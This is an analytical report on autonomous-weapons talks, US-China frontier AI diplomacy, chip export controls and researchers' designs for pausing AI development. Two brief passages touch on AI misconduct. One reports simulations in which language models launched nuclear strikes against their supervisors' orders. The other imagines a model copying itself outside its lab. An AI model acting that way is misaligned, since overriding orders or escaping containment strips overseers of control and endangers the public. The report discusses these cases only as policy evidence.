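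American officials added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Defenders of a weapon have often called it humane, as opponents of the Geneva Protocol did with gas in the 1920s and the US Army's lawyers did with blinding lasers in 1988. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, because a drone that reliably recognised tanks could spare people whom an artillery barrage would kill. But it depends on how reliable the software is in battle, and governments publish little about that.

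Russia delayed the first day of the conference by objecting to the agenda and later argued that existing law was enough. Under the consensus rule, any of the convention's 128 members could block a decision. Diplomats announced a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The experts will have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The members will decide only at the end whether it is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

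Most governments got a shorter timetable than the United States had proposed, but no promise of binding rules. The experts must work by consensus, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. The United States or Russia can therefore block a binding text again in 2028, so neither has given up anything yet. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

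### Whether a breakaway treaty is coming

Supporters of a treaty have enough countries to write one on their own. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, says that 130 countries support a binding instrument. That figure must include some countries outside the CCW, since the convention has fewer members than that. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating an instrument, which is still more than twice the 46 governments that began the cluster munitions ban in Oslo.

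No government appears to have invited others to a treaty conference on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Canada did so for landmines about five months after the CCW agreed on weak rules in 1996, and Norway opened its talks on cluster munitions about three months after the CCW failed to start negotiations in 2006. The seven governments that led the push in 2026 made their proposal inside the CCW. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028, because leaving now would let the United States and Russia say that the majority had abandoned talks it had just agreed to.

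Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who advises on the laws of war, wrote in February 2026 that a breakaway forum was "already emerging". SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) was more cautious, describing new processes as gaining ground while the CCW remained the main forum. The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Campaigners have more reason to press for that route after the Geneva result. Before the conference ended, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute had urged states to use every means "both within and beyond" the CCW.

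### Biden, Xi and nuclear decisions

While diplomats argued about weapons in general, the American and Chinese presidents reached two narrower understandings. In one, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

There are good reasons for such a pledge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national decision-makers. In one experiment, most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In another, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier in invented crises, so they don't show what a current system would do in a real one.

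Still, neither president gave up much in Lima. The Pentagon had said in 2022 that a human would stay involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and no leader has an obvious reason to hand that power to a machine. The understanding also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon is building a network that uses AI to sort information for commanders and plans to connect nuclear command systems to it. A president could make the final choice while relying on warnings and advice that software had selected.

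### Trump and Xi at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about a much broader understanding. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) is based on his account. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

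These statements differ in scope. A rule about "any military decisions" would require a person to take part whenever an armed drone chose a target, which goes further than anything the United States was willing to discuss as law in Geneva that week. A rule about major operations would let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. It would change almost nothing, because people already decide when to launch major operations.

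Bessent was paraphrasing, so we cannot tell from his remarks which version Xi accepted. He was also presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But in September, the two governments had each published nearly identical sentences setting up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. An agreement on military decisions needs to be at least that precise, since each army will have to turn it into orders.

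Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to check even if both governments wanted to. INF Treaty inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical sign. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update.

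The understanding may still be useful if it leads officers on both sides to compare their rules. But it is a weaker limit on what the United States builds or uses than the 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests, which other countries can check for themselves.

### Is the laser ban the right model?

Supporters of a treaty often cite Protocol IV, the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, as a precedent. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), Nunn says that governments judged a new capability's main effect unacceptable and banned it before armies had come to rely on it, while protecting lasers with other uses, such as rangefinders. She proposes the same approach to autonomy, banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control and regulating the rest.

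Nunn finds warnings in the CCW's other protocols. The one on incendiary weapons covers only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued ever since about which weapons that includes. She would therefore define a ban by what a system is allowed to do rather than what its maker calls it. She also fears that delay would do more damage with autonomous weapons than it did with landmines. Clearance teams can map and clear a minefield, but software targeting will be much harder to remove once armies have built it into their training and purchasing.

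Her strongest point is that there may still be time for a ban, if a ban has to come before widespread use. Activists say that armed drones have chosen and struck targets on their own in a few cases, but armies have not adopted such drones widely. NPR reports that people still remotely control the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

The comparison is imperfect because autonomy is already useful in war. Bruun observes that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons that states had shown no interest in using, such as blinding lasers. In 1995 American civilian officials could find no military need for blinding. Autonomy lets a drone finish an attack even if an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. It also means that each drone doesn't need its own trained pilot, which matters to an army that wants to launch thousands. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026)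 reports that the US military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier war, including a system that analysed data and recommended operations. People can still approve each recommendation, but the system's speed gives commanders a reason to want less human involvement.

Nunn's proposal covers only attacks on people, but it would still have this problem. Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so both armies would gain from drones that could hunt them without a pilot.

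Bruun also notes that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, cause no typical injury that makes them unlawful. A treaty could instead define them by how they select targets, as the Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine partly by how it goes off. Bruun thinks this would mean regulating how armies make decisions, perhaps for the first time.

Protocol IV, the ban on blinding laser weapons, has no inspections, but it has held because governments had little reason to cheat. A ban on useful autonomous weapons would give them a strong reason to do so. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, lists verification and the lack of an agreed definition among the main obstacles to regulating military AI. She concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power, and the record since 1899 supports her.

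The 1907 ban on bombing from the air resembles the present dispute over autonomous weapons more closely than the laser ban does. American officials now argue, as the French delegate did then, that existing rules are enough and that the technology is changing too quickly for new binding limits. The 1907 ban went ahead without France and most other air powers. A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons would risk the same result, although its members would include states, such as Austria and Brazil, that could build such weapons.

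## Frontier AI between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build most of them, and the US government has changed its position on limiting them. Joe Biden's administration signed joint statements about their dangers and opened talks with China. Donald Trump's administration has refused rules that it thinks would slow American companies, but it also began talks with China in 2026.

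### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The declaration set no tests that a model had to pass and no ceiling on what a company could build, so the United States, as leader, and China, as follower, could both sign it without limiting their own AI development.

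Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official American-Chinese talks on AI to the summit Biden and Xi Jinping held in San Francisco that month. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and in November the two presidents made their statement in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

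At the next large summit, held in Paris that February, about sixty countries including China signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The refusal showed the new administration's attitude, but it is weak evidence about whether Washington would accept a limit that also bound its rivals, because the Paris statement was not binding.

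In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. In the introduction Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, officials would counter Chinese influence in international bodies and enforce the controls on chip exports more strictly. Government experts would also test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration did not dismiss the dangers altogether. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

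### Beijing, May 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. In an interview broadcast on 14 May, he told CNBC (2026) that the two "A.I. superpowers" would discuss guardrails and set up a protocol for best practices. He said this was possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules "and then roll those out to the world".

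American officials had previously offered limits while the United States was ahead, on the atomic bomb in 1946 and MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union rejected both. Unlike those offers, Bessent's would not stop the follower from building anything, which helps explain why China was willing to discuss it.

He described the purpose as keeping the models away from non-state actors, such as criminal hackers. Anthropic, one of the three leading American companies, had recently produced a model called Mythos, which Bessent called a sudden jump in ability. The Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Neither government wants criminals to have such a tool. Washington and Moscow had a similar interest when they promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Two powers that are ahead of everyone else can restrict third parties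 without changing the balance between themselves.

The comparison does not hold in one respect, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. The strongest American models run on their owners' computers, so the owners can cut off a user. A serious rule to keep powerful models from non-state actors would therefore require much more of the Chinese companies.

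Beijing announced the result first. On 19 May foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue in interviews, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the newsletter Geopolitechs. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run by DigiChina at Stanford University, found only uncertain promise in the new channels.

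### The September agreement in two versions

By July the two governments were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On Sunday 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports.

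China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are an odd setting for a subject that both presidents call a matter of security. The setting explains why the American treasury secretary, rather than a general or an arms control official, became the main spokesman on AI risk. It also put the AI talks next to the tariff talks, where each side had things to trade, although chips were not among them.

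Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and together prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026).

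The two governments then published their own lists of what they had agreed. The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has AI in seventh place, after drug enforcement and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The texts quoted by ChinaTechNews match closely, with a few differences:

| | White House | Chinese government |
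|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not a separate class of very powerful systems. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little in practice, but if two governments cannot publish the same name for their subject, they will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

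Neither text defines one. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That link did not limit any weapons, but it was useful because each side could explain what its forces were doing.

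An AI warning may be harder to send. Suppose testers at an American company find that a model has copied itself to a rented computer outside the laboratory, and they shut it down within an hour. A warning would let Chinese companies look for the same fault in their own models, but it would also show them what the American model can do and how the company's security failed. The company and the officials it reported to would have good reason to say nothing. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with inspections.

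Chinese commentators wanted the next exchange to settle these details. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?") that negotiators had run short of time in September. It thought the two sides should agree on which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that stays silent. It also wanted more countries to have a voice. The proposal for consequences went well beyond anything either government had announced.

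The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who thought the smaller steps worthwhile. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. This is a fair defence of a dialogue that sets no limits, provided the officials meet.

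### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the heads of American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord and an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

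The Accord is the only measure of the autumn in which an American president asked the leading companies to restrain themselves. It could matter a good deal if the auditors are independent and see the companies' strongest unreleased models. But the companies hire the auditors, and because the commitments are voluntary, a company can legally ignore them. The deadlines concern how a company manages its models. They don't limit how powerful the models may become or require a company to slow down, so they are consistent with Trump's stated position.

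No Chinese company signed the Accord, and Chinese officials have no part in checking compliance. The Accord resembles the 2022 American pledge not to destroy satellites in tests, a limit that the leading power adopted by itself. Other countries can watch for satellite debris, but they have no comparable way to see whether a safety team in California is doing its job.

### Chips

Restrictions on advanced chips have limited China, the follower, far more than any of the talks have. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which was not Nvidia's best chip, in return for a share of the revenue. By May 2026 about ten Chinese firms reportedly had permission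 to buy it, though CNBC's interviewer told Bessent that Nvidia had delivered none.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which could import the chips legally. The Commerce Department moved to limit this with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

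Losing access to overseas chips could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, expected the gap between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The article's sources were unnamed, and a company that wants looser rules may exaggerate the harm. But lengthening the gap between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. That alone would add about three months to a Chinese lag that Epoch AI put at seven months.

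Chip controls differ from a restraint treaty because China has not agreed to them and the United States accepts no matching limit on its own models. The closest precedent is the American proposal of 1925 to ban gas exports, which failed when states without a chemical industry objected. In 2026 the United States did not need anyone's consent because it could regulate the chips and much of the equipment for making them. The chip rule also offers Chinese companies nothing in return, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power.

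The controls do cost American companies sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in 2025 that they had failed and had encouraged Chinese rivals to build their own chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent unintentionally gave this argument some support. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him on a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers, who were trying to develop a domestic supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will hold back Chinese AI for some time, but each year of controls also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

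### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he wanted from the next round of talks. He said the two sides expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and would have a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The plan contained no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observed. A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

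Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

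BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails but does not name any. The most concrete claim comes from Bessent, who said the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though his statements differ on how many decisions this covers.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Either way, in the months after September they published no list of reportable incidents and produced no shared standard for testing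 models.

Abiri called the dialogue a good first step. But he pointed out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. He thought an idea that had become American policy was an obstacle. Nine days before the summit, Bessent had mentioned testing before release, so he and Abiri were not far apart, but they differed over whether governments should require the tests or only exchange information about them.

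### Which side each measure limits

| Measure | Whom it limits | What it requires | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Neither side | Exchanges of views | Does not apply |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Neither side yet | Warnings, of a kind still undefined | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Safety teams and outside auditors, then minimum controls | Auditors the companies hire |
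| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies, and American sellers | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | US Commerce Department |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Both armies, if the governments write it into orders | Human involvement in military decisions | Nobody |

The chip rule is the only one of these measures that is law, and the only one that restricts how fast a country, in this case the follower, can build frontier AI. The leader's own limits are voluntary and concern safety procedures, and the joint measures have so far committed both sides only to talk. Washington has not asked Beijing to sign anything unfair and could defend the arrangement on that ground, but it has not had to ask because it controls the chips.

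### Trump's objection to slowing

In September, Trump played down the need to slow AI, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, China catches up.

The objection is strong against a slowdown by one side. If Chinese models trail by seven months and American companies stop for three, the lead falls to about four months, assuming the Chinese companies continue at the same pace. A pause of seven months would erase it. In practice the lead would probably shrink somewhat less, because followers learn from published research and, American companies complain, from the answers that American models give. They would have less to copy during a pause.

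The argument is much weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check, because the gap would then stay roughly the same. Trump's refusal of global rules covers such a limit too, and Bessent has added a reason that applies to it. After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. On this view the lead itself protects the country, so even a fair freeze would have a drawback, because American defenders would have to stop improving too.

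### Companies that slowed and companies that did not want to

In September 2026 two of the leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that they were slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's slowdown a precaution and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That month an Anthropic researcher had resigned over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%.

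These announcements go against the simplest version of the race argument, since leading companies chose to give up some speed without a Chinese promise to do the same. It is hard to say how much speed they gave up, because outsiders cannot see how fast a company would otherwise have moved, and a company can delay one model's release while it works on the next. Amodei's warning suggests that he would not slow indefinitely if Chinese companies kept advancing.

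OpenAI favoured narrower cooperation. Shortly before the summit, it asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities and threats. This is close to what Bessent proposed to the Chinese, and it would place little burden on OpenAI.

Other parts of the industry have campaigned against restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose rules that it thought would hold back American AI. OpenAI was later one of the two companies that slowed down, so both positions can exist within one company. AI companies have more commercially at stake than the chemical companies that lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, since the limits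 under discussion would apply to their main product.

### China's proposals and its distrust of arms control

China presents itself as the government that wants rules. In July 2026 Xi called in Shanghai for shared governance rules and technical standards. He later said at the White House that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. After the September summit Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

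These proposals would also benefit China. An international body in which every state has a voice would give China more influence over American companies. Many developing countries share its complaint that a few rich countries control the technology. Li Qiang warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's position resembles the one it took with Russia on weapons in space. Still, shared technical standards would also bind Chinese companies, and a government that feared such rules would be unlikely to keep asking for them.

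Beijing has been much warier of agreements that limit numbers or capabilities. For years it has refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear arsenals, arguing that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should cut first. In July 2024 it suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. EconoTimes reported that when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but no new arms control.

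A similar distrust would make sense for AI, because a cap on the power of new models would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, while the United States could go on restricting chips under its own laws. China's September list includes no offer to cap or slow its development, and American officials did not mention asking for one in their published accounts. Beijing's enthusiasm for global rules has therefore not been seriously tested.

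### Narrow talks under pressure

Bessent's policy is to talk about shared dangers while keeping up the pressure on chips. He argued in New York that the two nations had to show they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Analysts who expect little from broader diplomacy tend to accept at least the talks on shared dangers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI essential to their competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts expected modest steps that might lead to deeper cooperation later.

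The incident channel would probably not exist if it had depended on a deal over chips, which is the practical case for keeping the two subjects separate. Separating them let Bessent get agreement on the channel within a week of proposing it. But Chinese officials can't be expected to forget about chips when they discuss incidents. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new chip curbs would test the fragile détente between the two countries. The channel depends on governments reporting their own accidents, and a government has less reason to do so if it thinks its rival is trying to hold it back.

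Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters reports that the agenda includes tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

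## Whether an AI front-runner gains by agreeing to limits

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a limit on how capable frontier AI may become, so the detailed designs for one come from researchers. Most of these designs would shrink or eliminate the American lead. Whether the United States would gain from such a deal depends on how large its lead is and how much China could do in secret while American companies held back.

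### What the proposed agreements would require

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, while the Trump administration uses the term for all AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs, the computations that produce a new model. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above a hundredth of that size. Companies had already exceeded this limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, or their equivalent outside monitored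 sites. The coalition would also prohibit some research, but people could keep using existing models.

The draft lists the loss of the American lead among its costs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Protocol IV banned blinding lasers. The ban is a precedent for acting early, but no industry depended on blinding lasers.

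Plan A would slow development instead of halting it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under a 2029 agreement, they move almost all AI chips into data centres that the other side can audit and gradually raise a shared ceiling on capability. In 2035 they pause development once models match the best human experts, and use those models for safety research until 2040.

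Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, argues that China might accept the deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. A tie avoids the one-sidedness that Soviet leaders saw in the Baruch Plan, but it makes the deal harder to sell in Washington. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, begins its list of common criticisms with the claims that America would never do it and that China never would.

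Equal ceilings also don't settle how to divide the chips. Plan A would let each country's production of computing power and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post about the scenario, predicts that the division will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would cut into China's lead, presumably in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. The battleship treaty of 1922 settled a similar question with fixed ratios, but Japan resented its share and later left. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining how the two governments would monitor each other but hardly addressing how they would make joint decisions.

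A further problem is how such limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke recommends a five-year cap on training while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse.

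A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest large AI data centre to date took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Leaving it out seems unrealistic, because an American president would probably insist on a withdrawal clause, as Nixon's officials did for that treaty.

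### How large the lead is

Most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. Dan Wang gives that range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026. Epoch AI's average is seven months, and CAISI's estimate is about eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The shortest recent estimate is for models that anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

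The gap looks smaller in test scores, where a few points can take months to gain. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October and called this the lowest on record. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) had reported a lower figure, Stanford's 2.7%, in April. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" (quoted in Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

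The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong credits China's open publication of models with keeping its companies near the frontier despite their shortage of chips. A follower that stays only a few months behind with so much less computing power is probably also learning a great deal from the leader.

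### What happens when the leader stops

If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that it would take longer. He models a follower that improves both through its own research and by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. In the model, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows. The follower then has to rely on its own slower research.

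If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. At the moment the leader stops, δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, this ratio must be about four, so diffusion supplies about 80% of its initial progress. The full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%.

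The 12 months are therefore an input. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from them. Nobody has measured the true share. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula would give 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

### Why a pause gets harder to hold

Suppose both countries now agree to stop improving their models for 36 months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research doubles every 12. A country that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has more chips with which to cover the same distance, as the example shows:

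| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The last column depends on values that Gan made up for illustration. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. Compared with racing, each country gains 1.5 from a pause and 2.2 from a successful breakout. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both race.

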